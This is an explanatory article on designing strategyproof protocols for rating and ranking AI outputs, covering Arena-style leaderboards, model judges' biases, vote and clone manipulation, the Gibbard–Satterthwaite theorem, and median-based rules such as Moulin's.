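# Rating and ranking AI outputs so that no evaluator can tilt the result

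## What a rating protocol does and who might distort it

Many tasks that people give to AI systems, such as drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis, have no answer key. To find out which system does them better, developers and researchers ask *raters*, which may be people or software, to judge the outputs, and then combine the judgements into a ranking. Many raters today are *model judges*, language models that grade the work of other models. The *candidates* being compared can be single outputs or whole models. The *submitter* is the person or company that enters a candidate, usually the model's developer.

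The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality. When the paper was written, the top model won only 58% of its votes against the model in twentieth place, so a small boost to a model's score can move it past many rivals.

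### The parts of a protocol

A *protocol* is the whole procedure for getting from candidates to a ranking. It starts with an assignment, which sets who rates what. Each rater then submits a ballot, which can be a score, a ranking, or a *pairwise comparison* (a judgement of which of two candidates is better). Aggregation calculates a result from the ballots, and a tie-break orders any candidates that are still tied.

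*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes how Arena handled these parts. Software assigned two models to each visitor's prompt, favoring new models and pairs whose relative strength was still uncertain. Visitors voted for one reply, the other, or a tie, and learned the models' names only afterward. To aggregate the votes, the platform fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a single strength and uses these strengths to calculate the chance that one candidate beats another. It then sorted the models by strength.

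A tie can occur when a rater finds two outputs equally good, or when two candidates finish level after aggregation. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, note that a common shortcut for the first case is to count the vote as half a win and half a loss for each side. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, held that it makes no sense to ask whether a voting scheme is open to manipulation before knowing how it breaks ties.

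Separating the parts of a protocol helps show which one is responsible for a result. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are automatic benchmarks that use a strong model as judge. Arena-Hard's developers reported closer agreement with human rankings and credited their careful choice of prompts. But the two benchmarks also used different ballots, so the source of the advantage was unclear. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one part at a time and found that the Arena-Hard prompts did improve agreement with Arena's human ranking in every combination they tried.

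In a small example of a complete set of ballots, seven raters each score three outputs, A, B and C, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Rater 6 | Rater 7 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.86 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.86 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.71 |

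A candidate's *median score* is the middle rating when its ratings are sorted, or the lower of the two middle ratings if there is an even number. We can also turn the same scores into pairwise votes by counting a higher score for one output as a vote for it over the other. A then beats both B and C by 4 to 3, and B beats C by 4 to 2, with a tie from rater 3, who gave both a 3.

### Ranking outputs and ranking models

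A, B and C are answers to one prompt, and every rater has seen all of them. A developer might run such a comparison to pick the best of several drafts or to collect training data. Ranking models involves more outputs, *mn* for *n* models and *m* prompts, and a model's place summarizes how it did across the prompts. If the mix of prompts changes, the ranking can change too, even if every output and every opinion stays the same. On an open platform, each vote compares only two models on a prompt the voter chose, so the ranking has to combine many partial comparisons made by different people on different prompts.

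Gao and colleagues found that the model judges that most often agreed with people about single pairs of outputs did not always produce the best rankings of models. One likely reason is that a few mistakes that all favour the same developer may distort a ranking more than frequent mistakes spread evenly across models, which can still leave the models in the right order given enough prompts.

### Who can tilt the result

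A rater may misreport their opinion to get a result they prefer. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and three alternatives, here called X, Y and Z. The alternative with the most first places wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The first voter ranks X first and the second ranks Y first. The third prefers Z, then Y, then X. If the third voter honestly votes for Z, all three alternatives tie and X wins. The third voter can get a better result by voting for Y, which then wins with two votes.

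Raters of AI outputs can have similar motives, particularly when their answers train a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes paid labelers who misreport so that the trained model repeats narratives they favour. On a leaderboard, a rater can try to help one model by voting falsely between two others. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that such votes shift the target's rank because they change the estimated strength of its competitors.

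One voter among millions has little influence, but a coordinated group or one person with many accounts has more. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites a demonstration in which a few hundred injected votes, against a total of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking. Fleisig and colleagues ran simulations using about 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models. Manipulated votes making up less than 2% of the total lifted many of the models by two or three places.

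A submitter can tilt the result without changing any votes by entering a *clone*, which is a copy or near-copy of a candidate under a different name. Hays and colleagues call the main benefit the lottery-ticket effect. Each clone collects its own votes, which are partly a matter of luck, and the submitter needs only the luckiest copy to rank high. If the draws were independent, entering a model three times would raise its chance of having a copy come first from 10% to 27%. Real clones also change the competition for everybody, which can help or hurt, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. The gain does not depend on flawed voters, since their proof assumes that every vote is honest and follows the statistical model that the platform fits. Fleisig and colleagues describe how entering copies of an unrelated model can also help, if the favoured candidate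 beats that model by more than its rivals do.

People can also distort a ranking through their choice of prompts, even if every vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a model that handles Amharic well while its rivals cannot process it. Anyone who wants that model to rise can keep prompting in Amharic and voting truthfully. In their tests, extra prompts equal to about a tenth of the data raised some models by as much as 15 places. The distortion can also carry over to later tests, since researchers who reuse the collected prompts to test new models will favour models similar to the one that was promoted.

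Finally, a rater with no stake in the outcome may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues separate careless voters, who click at random, from conscientious ones who face a question with no clear answer. To measure the effect of careless voting, they replaced 10% of the votes in a set of 55,000 with random labels and tracked the rankings of three models. One rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third did not move. They also gave four computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to assess answers to open-ended questions. The students still agreed very little, so low agreement does not identify a bad rater.

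Whether such disagreement counts as error depends on what the vote is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* distinguishes two standards for a collective decision: that the procedure treat everyone's opinion in the right way, and that the result match a fact that holds independently of the vote. A summary that invents a figure is wrong no matter how many raters like it, but a preference for short poems is hardly a mistake. Most rankings of AI models mix questions of fact with questions of preference, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement a protocol should remove.

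### Strategyproofness and its limits

A protocol is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by reporting anything but a true opinion, whatever the other raters report. Write *f* for the protocol, *tᵢ* for rater *i*'s true opinion, *rᵢ* for any other report that rater might make, and *r₋ᵢ* for everyone else's reports. If *uᵢ* measures how much rater *i* likes a result, the condition is

*uᵢ*(*f*(*tᵢ*, *r₋ᵢ*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*f*(*rᵢ*, *r₋ᵢ*)) for every rater, every true opinion and every set of reports.

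Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a weaker version, in which a misreport may gain a rater up to some small amount ε.

Preventing strategic rating has benefits beyond fairness. Conitzer and Walsh point out that when voters act strategically, nobody learns how popular the losing alternatives really were, and well-informed voters gain influence over the rest. The first problem is serious for AI evaluation, because developers often want the ratings as well as the winner. But the guarantee covers only one rater acting alone, so it doesn't protect against groups, clones, slanted prompts or honest mistakes.

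Even this narrow guarantee is hard to get. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers procedures that use every voter's ranking to select a single winner without using chance. If voters may hold any order of preference and at least three candidates can win, the procedure is either manipulable or a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners. A protocol that publishes a full ranking still puts one candidate first, so the theorem applies to any rater who cares about the top place.

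The case of two voters shows why. If the first voter's ballot is fixed with X on top, the second voter's menu is the set of candidates that the second voter can still make win. Under a strategyproof rule, the winner must be the second voter's favourite on that menu, because otherwise the second voter would gain by voting differently. It also follows that X is always on the menu, that the menu depends only on the first voter's top choice, and that any candidate both voters rank first wins.

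Now suppose the menu contains X and Y but not Z. Let the first voter's true order be X, Z, Y and the second voter's be Z, Y, X. Honest ballots elect Y. But the first voter prefers Z to Y and can get Z by ranking it first, since both ballots then start with Z, so the rule is manipulable. A strategyproof rule must therefore give the second voter either no choice, which makes the first voter a dictator, or a completely free choice, which makes the second voter the dictator. A similar argument excludes rules that switch between these two cases.

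Gibbard's 1973 result covers any form of ballot, including scores and approvals as well as rankings. If chance plays no part, no one is a dictator and at least three outcomes are possible, then some participant has no ballot that is best in all circumstances. Suppose three raters mark each of three outputs as acceptable or not, the output with the most marks wins, and alphabetical order again breaks ties. The third rater prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If one of the others approves Y and the other approves X and Y, the third rater should approve X alone, because X then ties with Y at two marks and wins, whereas approving Y as well would elect Y. If instead one of the others approves Z and the other approves Y and Z, approving X alone elects Z, while approving both X and Y elects Y. Both ballots are honest, but the third rater has to guess how the others will vote to know which is better.

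Adding chance to a voting rule helps only to a limited extent. Gibbard's 1977 paper extends the result to rules under which voters submit rankings and the winner is chosen partly by lottery. One strategyproof rule picks a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Another picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard calls these examples unattractive, and he proves that every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules, each of which either lets only one voter affect the outcome or allows only two candidates to win.

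The condition on preferences leaves the most room for a strategyproof rule. Suppose the alternatives lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies on either side of their favourite. Conitzer and Walsh explain that choosing the median of the voters' favourites is then strategyproof, with no dictator and no lottery. However, voters must already have such preferences. Conitzer and Walsh observe that an organiser who rejects every ballot that does not fit the pattern merely forces some voters to misreport.

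## Choosing what to ask: scores, rankings or pairwise comparisons

A rater with several drafts of a letter can score each one, rank them all, or pick the better of two at a time. The table compares these three types of ballot for *n* candidates.

| Ballot | What the rater does | What the answers reveal | What a dishonest rater can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Gives *n* separate grades | Order, size of the gaps, and whether anything is good enough, if raters use the scale alike | Exaggerate, with top grades for favourites and bottom grades for rivals |
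| Ranking | Orders all *n* at once | Order only | Move a strong rival to the bottom |
| Pairwise comparisons | Picks a winner up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times | Which of two is better | Reverse a verdict, including one between two rivals |

In the earlier example with seven raters, outputs A and B tie with a mean score of 3.86. Rater 1 likes A best, and their honest score for B is 4. If they give B a 1 instead, B's mean falls to 3.43 and A wins alone. On a ranking ballot, the same rater could move B down only one place, below C. In pairwise votes, rater 1 already votes for A over B and can't give that vote more weight. But a false vote for C over B would turn B's 4–2 win over C into a 3–3 draw. Comparisons limit how much one rater's report can change the result, though Gibbard's theorem still applies to them.

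### The case for comparisons

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that absolute ratings are hard to give. Suppose a person must rate an AI system's action *a* with a number *V*(*a*) between 0 and 1. The right number depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done, and the rater may know neither. A comparison *C*(*a*, *a′*) gives the rater a second action to judge against. It is positive if *a* is better and negative if *a′* is better, and Christiano would accept answers of just +1 or −1.

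Christiano argues that if raters tried to spread their scores over the whole scale, the scores would have to be both sensitive enough to register small improvements and very consistent with one another, and that these demands conflict. A rater who uses 0.71 and 0.72 to mark a real difference has to remember next week what 0.71 meant. Christiano also considers letting the rater study the system at length to learn what it can do, which he finds sound in principle but unrealistic for actual evaluations.

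If the comparison *C*(*a*, *a′*) equals the difference in scores, *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a′*), comparisons and scores favour the same action. But comparisons can also be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Christiano treats this case as a game in which two players each choose an option and the better option wins. If a system trained on such comparisons converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium, which here means choosing each option a third of the time. He finds that acceptable because no alternative reliably outperforms the options chosen. The equilibrium is less useful for a leaderboard, which must rank the options, because X, Y and Z come out equal.

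Comparisons measure how outputs differ in quality, not whether any of them is good. In the same formula, adding a constant to every *V* leaves every difference unchanged, so three dangerous medical answers can produce exactly the same votes as three excellent ones. Evaluators who need to know whether the winner is good enough must ask that separately or include a reference output of known quality.

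In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested model judges on 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The judges either graded each abstract from 1 to 10 or compared abstracts in pairs. Huang and Zhou turned the pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss. Grades and Elo ratings ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with human scores of 0.42 and 0.41. But 97% of the grades fell between 6 and 8, and the acceptance threshold was 6. Grading therefore identified only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the threshold, compared with 66.4% for Elo.

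Elo's advantage came from where its scores sat on the scale. Win records have no natural place on a scale from 1 to 10, so Huang and Zhou stretched them to fill it, which helped push weak papers below 6. They then ran both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human decisions did. With these cutoffs, grading agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo did, scoring 0.112 against 0.079 on a measure where 0 is chance. It also needed only about a quarter as many calls to the model. Neither method did well compared with a single human reviewer, who scored 0.341.

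### When more than one answer is reasonable

Most ballots require a single answer to each question, even if the rater finds two equally defensible. Whether a reply is toxic, for example, can depend on who reads it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem, which they later named *rating indeterminacy*, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They contrast forced choice, where the rater picks one option, with a *response set*, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

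Suppose 60% of raters answer Yes to a forced question and 40% answer No. It may be that 60% accept only Yes and 40% only No. Or 40% accept only Yes, 20% accept only No, and the remaining 40% accept both and split evenly when they have to choose. The totals are identical, but Yes is reasonable to 60% of raters in the first case and to 80% in the second. In general, leaving careless mistakes aside,

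*o* = *Fθ*,

where *θ* lists the share of raters with each response set, *F* gives the chance that a rater with a certain set picks each option, and *o* is the forced-choice result. For a yes-or-no question *θ* has three entries and *o* has two, so many different values of *θ* fit the same result. Collecting more forced answers doesn't help.

The loss matters when developers check a model judge against people. They usually combine the human answers into one "correct" label per item and count how often the judge matches it. A judge that finds the same options reasonable as people do, but picks differently when in doubt, can therefore look worse than it is. Guerdan and colleagues found that judges differ widely in how often they would accept more than one answer. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge that picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one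 ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

They recommend adding a *Maybe* option, or a *Tie* for comparisons, and telling raters exactly when to use it. If that is impossible, they recommend collecting response sets and measuring how closely people and the judge agree on the probability that each option is reasonable. For older data, about 100 ratings collected in both forms were enough to estimate *F* and recover most of the benefit.

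The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This worst-case figure rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained only forced-choice answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to vary the assumed probability that a person would have accepted a second option. When that probability was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as theirs.

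### Why coarse scores produce ties

A language model asked for a grade assigns a probability to each possible grade. Evaluators commonly keep only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the mean of all grades, weighted by their probabilities, generally worked better.

Suppose a judge gives one output a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first tends to narrow the distribution, so the mean then adds less information beyond the most likely grade.

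The chance of a tie depends on how raters spread their grades. If a share *pₖ* of all ratings lands on grade *k*, two outputs picked at random get the same grade with probability Σ*pₖ*². With five grades in equal use, the chance is 20%, and with a hundred it is 1%. But if raters use only three grades, equally often, the chance is a third, however many grades the scale offers. In Huang and Zhou's test, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest grade, so a top 20 could not be picked from the grades alone.

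*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) asked four models to grade answers on a five-point scale and to compare the same answers in pairs. The grades and comparisons conflicted in 23% to 37% of pairs, including pairs where the grades were equal but the comparison had a winner. Coarse grades explain only part of this conflict. Using a 100-point scale with probability-weighted means cut the rate from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

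When a pairwise comparison disagrees with the scores, the comparison may be wrong. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two models repeat each of 29 comparisons 50 times. The answers were deliberately well matched, and the models' own average scores for them differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. In this small set, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

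### Style, order and cycles

Whether a model judge compares answers in pairs or scores them separately also affects how easily irrelevant style sways it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer a judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for preferences based on separate scores.

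Part of the difference may be that scores are coarse. When two answers were equally good, the four judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Coarseness doesn't explain all of the difference, though. Tripathi and colleagues also made answers that broke formatting instructions sound more assertive, then compared them with answers that followed every instruction. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply for the milder violations, while scoring stayed about as accurate as before. However, Wang, Zhang and Choi cite evidence that judges are more easily fooled by text designed to deceive them when they score answers separately.

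A preference for a certain style is not always an error. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model judges with people on 30 pairs of answers that differed in formatting. Four judges favoured the version with headings, bullets and similar markup 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, roughly matched people's preferences.

Scoring answers separately removes the effect of which answer comes first. *J1* (2025) trained scoring and pairwise versions of the same judge, and the scoring version was more accurate when a verdict counted only if it held in both orders. But scoring has its own order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that models favour grades at certain positions in the list of options, and that the order of the criteria also shifts scores.

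In a ranking of three or more answers, the order of any two can depend on the others. Tripathi and colleagues had models rank two answers, A and B, alongside a third, then replaced the third. The order of A and B reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, most often when the replaced answer came first in the list.

The damage that order effects do to a final ranking depends on how close the candidates are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models on texts that people had already rated. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of school texts. Its ranking still had a 0.68 correlation with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as that of a model that kept 78% of its verdicts. Most reversals involved texts of similar quality, where a wrong verdict does little harm to the overall order. Across all the tests, consistency on pairs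 with a wide gap in quality predicted the ranking's accuracy, but overall consistency did not reliably predict it.

This is less reassuring for a leaderboard with scores as close as Arena's, where pairs of closely matched models decide the positions people care about. Brocai and Becker make the same exception for such pairs.

Cycles follow a similar pattern. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more inconsistent triples when the compared models were closer in quality, and more with a weaker judge. Published rates vary widely:

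- Brocai and Becker found strict cycles in 0.0% of triples. In 4% to 29% of triples, though, A tied with B and B with C, but A and C did not tie.
- *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. They were concentrated in certain documents, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one.
- Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 7.6% of samples for a large Llama 3 model and 10.8% for a small one.
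- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Some of this variation comes from how researchers treat ties. The pattern that Brocai and Becker found most often is not necessarily a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

### Designing the ballot

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. *TrustJudge* favours finer scales because they reduce conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts. A reasonable compromise is to use about six grades and, where the model's probability for each grade is available, to average the grades weighted by those probabilities. This separates many outputs that would otherwise tie.

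Each grade should come with a description, so that raters have a similar idea of what a 3 means. Descriptions alone will not make a model use the whole scale. Huang and Zhou's judge had them and still scored nearly everything between 6 and 8. Showing it similar papers with known scores lowered the rank correlation to 0.37, probably because the example scores covered too little of the range, so examples should include very bad and very good work. For model judges, it also helps to list the grades in several random orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues found that a few orders are enough for most models.

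Raters should be able to call a tie and have a clear rule for when to do so. Since model judges rarely use the option, evaluators can also infer ties by running every comparison in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends recording a tie, or asking a person, whenever the verdict changes with the order. Running both orders doubles the number of calls, but a fixed correction would not work because the bias can differ between types of text. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts and 3% of the time on student essays. With human raters, showing each order to half of them serves the same purpose.

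Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, and the judges still favoured wordier answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length, but that could remove the content that made it better. Comparing answers of similar length is safer where there are enough of them.

Finally, ballots should stay sealed until everyone has voted, and model judges should not see earlier scores in their prompts. Sealed ballots hinder tactical votes that depend on knowing how others will vote, like the one in Conitzer and Walsh's example. They don't stop a rater from shifting a mean with exaggerated scores, because a score of 1 for a rival lowers the rival's average whatever the other raters report.

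## Scoring each candidate by its median rating

Exaggerating can help a rater's favorite win when candidates are scored by their mean, because every point a rater adds or takes away changes the mean. In the example with seven raters, rater 7 likes C best and honestly gives A a 3, B a 4 and C a 5. When everyone rates honestly, C comes last with a mean of 3.71. If rater 7 drops A and B to 1, A's mean falls to 3.57 and B's to 3.43, so C comes first. The medians stay at 4 for A and B and 3 for C.

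### Why misreporting a score does not pay

Suppose a rater wants a candidate's published score to be as close as possible to their own opinion of it. Sort the ratings from the other six raters, and let *L* be the third lowest and *U* the fourth lowest. The median of all seven then depends on the last rater's report *r*:

- If *r* is below *L*, the median is *L*.
- If *r* lies between *L* and *U*, the median is *r*.
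- If *r* is above *U*, the median is *U*.

The rater can therefore obtain any score from *L* to *U*, but no other. An honest report already produces the score in that range closest to the rater's opinion, so no false report can do better. For rater 7, the other six ratings of A are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so *L* and *U* are both 4 and rater 7 cannot change A's median.

The same proof works for any odd number of raters. With an even number, it works if the protocol always takes the lower of the two middle ratings, but not if it averages them, as many software packages do by default. Suppose three raters give an output 2, 4 and 5, and a fourth thinks it deserves a 3. Averaging the two middle ratings gives 3.5 if the fourth rater is honest, but 3, the score they wanted, if they report a 2.

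Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, trace the habit of averaging the two middle ratings to Francis Galton, who argued for the median in 1907, and consider this habit his one mistake. They prefer the lower middle rating to the upper one because it rewards agreement. With the lower middle rating, an output rated 3, 3, 4 and 4 scores higher than one rated 2, 2, 5 and 5. The upper middle rating would reverse the order.

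The proof concerns the score a rater wants published, which may differ from their opinion of the output. If a company pays someone to lower a competitor's score, that person wants the score to be 1 and will report a 1. This is not a misreport as the proof defines it. The median only removes the incentive to report a score more extreme than the one a rater wants, so it does not deter hostile raters. The damage they can do is limited by how few of them there are.

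### Moulin's theorem

A rater who wants a score near their own opinion has what economists call *single-peaked* preferences, like the voters in the earlier example of tax rates. The peak is the rater's ideal score. Preferences need not be symmetric around it, so someone whose ideal is 3 may mind a 4 more than a 1.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategyproof rules for such preferences that meet two further conditions. The rule must treat all raters alike, and it must never publish a score if every rater would prefer some other one. Every rule of this kind adds *n* − 1 fixed votes to the *n* real ones and takes the median of the whole set:

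*f*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = median(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁).

The organiser chooses the fixed votes *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁ before seeing any ratings. The total number of ratings and fixed votes is always odd, so there is a single middle value.

Moulin considered only rules in which each rater reports just a peak. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that this restriction excludes no strategyproof rule that meets the second condition, because all such rules depend only on the peaks. He also shows that the theorem holds on any scale with at least two points, so it covers a ballot with five grades. Without the second condition, a rule could have *n* + 1 fixed votes, enough to outnumber the raters. If an organiser placed them all at 3, every candidate would score 3 whatever the raters thought, so the rule would be impossible to manipulate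 but useless.

With seven raters there are six fixed votes, and their position decides what the rule publishes.

| Position of the six fixed votes | Published score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | Lowest rating | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Four at 1, two at 5 | Third-lowest rating | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Three at 1, three at 5 | Median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All at 5 | Highest rating | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evenly spaced, from 1.57 to 4.43 | Between the median and the mean in character | 3.29 | 3.86 | 3 |

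The second row suits a developer who worries more about overrating a bad output than underrating a good one. Three hostile raters can force the third-lowest rating down to 1, but it takes five raters to force it up to 5. Forcing the ordinary median to either extreme takes four.

Balinski and Laraki prove a narrower result. If the published score must rise whenever every rater gives a higher grade, the only strategyproof rules are those that sort the ratings from lowest to highest and publish the one at a fixed position, such as the median or the third lowest. A fixed vote in the middle of the scale can violate this requirement. For example, with three raters and two fixed votes at 3, ratings of 1, 1 and 4 produce a published score of 3, and the score is still 3 when every rater goes up by one to 2, 2 and 5.

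More rules are strategyproof if raters care only about distance from their ideal score, so that someone whose ideal is 3 finds a 2 and a 4 equally bad. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) show in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* that the additional rules are versions of Moulin's medians with jumps. An organiser can rarely be sure that raters' preferences are this symmetric, and Moulin's rules are strategyproof without this symmetry.

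Moulin's rules also resist manipulation by groups. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, explains that when preferences are single-peaked, any rule that no individual can manipulate is also safe from coordinated misreporting by several raters. As with a single rater, this doesn't stop a group whose members all want a competitor to score 1 from giving it a 1, because they are reporting their true preference.

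### Keeping the average without the incentive to exaggerate

Many websites publish averages, and their users expect a score that reflects everyone's rating. In *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, LeGrand and Cytron look for a strategyproof rule that behaves more like the mean. Their main example is the film *Videodrome*, which five critics rated 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.716. If each critic wanted the mean to be as close as possible to their own rating, the critic who gave 0.88 would do better by reporting 1, which would raise the mean to 0.74.

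The other critics could respond by adjusting their own reports. LeGrand and Cytron work out what happens if everyone keeps adjusting their report to bring the mean as close as possible to their honest rating. In this example, the adjustments can stop at reports of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.7. LeGrand and Cytron prove that there is always a set of reports that no one would adjust further. There may be several such sets for the same honest ratings, but they all have the same mean.

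They propose collecting ratings once, calculating the mean that would result after raters had finished adjusting their ratings strategically, and publishing that mean. A rater then has no reason to exaggerate, because the calculation already applies the exaggeration that would help them most. A false rating would only direct the calculation toward a score the rater does not want.

This procedure is one of Moulin's medians, with the fixed votes spaced evenly over the scale. For five raters, these votes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The median of these four votes and the five *Videodrome* ratings is 0.7, the same result as in the simulated contest.

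This rule differs most clearly from the ordinary median when opinion is split. If three raters give 0 and two give 1, the ordinary median is 0, and the two ratings of 1 have no effect. With the evenly spaced votes included, the score is 0.4, which is the mean. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that it matches the mean whenever every rater chooses one end of the scale or the other.

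LeGrand and Cytron also vary how far the simulated reports may go beyond the real scale. If the reports may run from −99 to 100, the *Videodrome* score becomes 0.8, the ordinary median. To find the range whose scores come closest to the mean, they used critics' ratings of 4,581 films from the review site Metacritic. The best range was about −0.84 to 1.90, and its scores typically differed from the mean by about 0.03. That is a small difference to accept for removing the incentive to exaggerate. However, the best range depends on the data, and film critics may agree more than people who rate AI outputs. The comparison also assumes that the critics rated sincerely.

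### How many dishonest raters the median withstands

The *breakdown point* measures protection against raters who will report anything at all. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, define it for small groups as the largest share of ratings that someone could replace without being able to push the result arbitrarily far. For the median of *n* ratings it is

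⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ / *n*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It approaches one half as the group grows. For the mean it is always zero, since one sufficiently extreme rating can take the mean anywhere.

With seven raters, the formula gives 3/7, or about 43%. A score on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot move arbitrarily far, but the equivalent guarantee is that three dishonest raters cannot move the median outside the range of the honest ratings. At least four of the seven ratings are at or below the median, and at most three of those are dishonest, so at least one honest rating is at or below the median. By the same reasoning, at least one honest rating is at or above it.

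If raters 5, 6 and 7 all give A a 1 and the other four honestly rate it 5, 5, 4 and 3, the median of all seven ratings is 3, the lowest honest rating. If rater 4 also gives A a 1, the median drops to 1, even though the remaining honest ratings are 5, 5 and 4.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a method for grading the harmfulness of medical answers, overstates what the median guarantees. It takes the median of five model judges and claims that if two of them are unreliable, the result still equals the median of the other three. That is true if one unreliable score is too high and the other too low, but not if both err in the same direction. With reliable scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unreliable scores of 1, the median is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Two unreliable judges can therefore move the result to the lowest or highest reliable score, which gives them a lot of influence when the reliable judges disagree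 widely.

Adding one rater to an odd-sized group does not increase the number of bad ratings the median can withstand. The median withstands no bad ratings with two raters, one with three or four, and two with five or six.

This matters for benchmarks that drop judges with a conflict of interest. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models conduct legal consultations, using three model judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It excludes a judge when the model under test comes from the same developer, and then takes the mean of the two remaining scores instead of the median of three. The five highest-ranked models all come from those three developers, so their scores lack the protection that the median gives the other models.

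Zhang and colleagues also compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on what the judges were assessing. For the two measures that required the most legal judgement, switching rules would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The comparison shows that the two rules give different results often enough to matter, but it doesn't show which one is more accurate.

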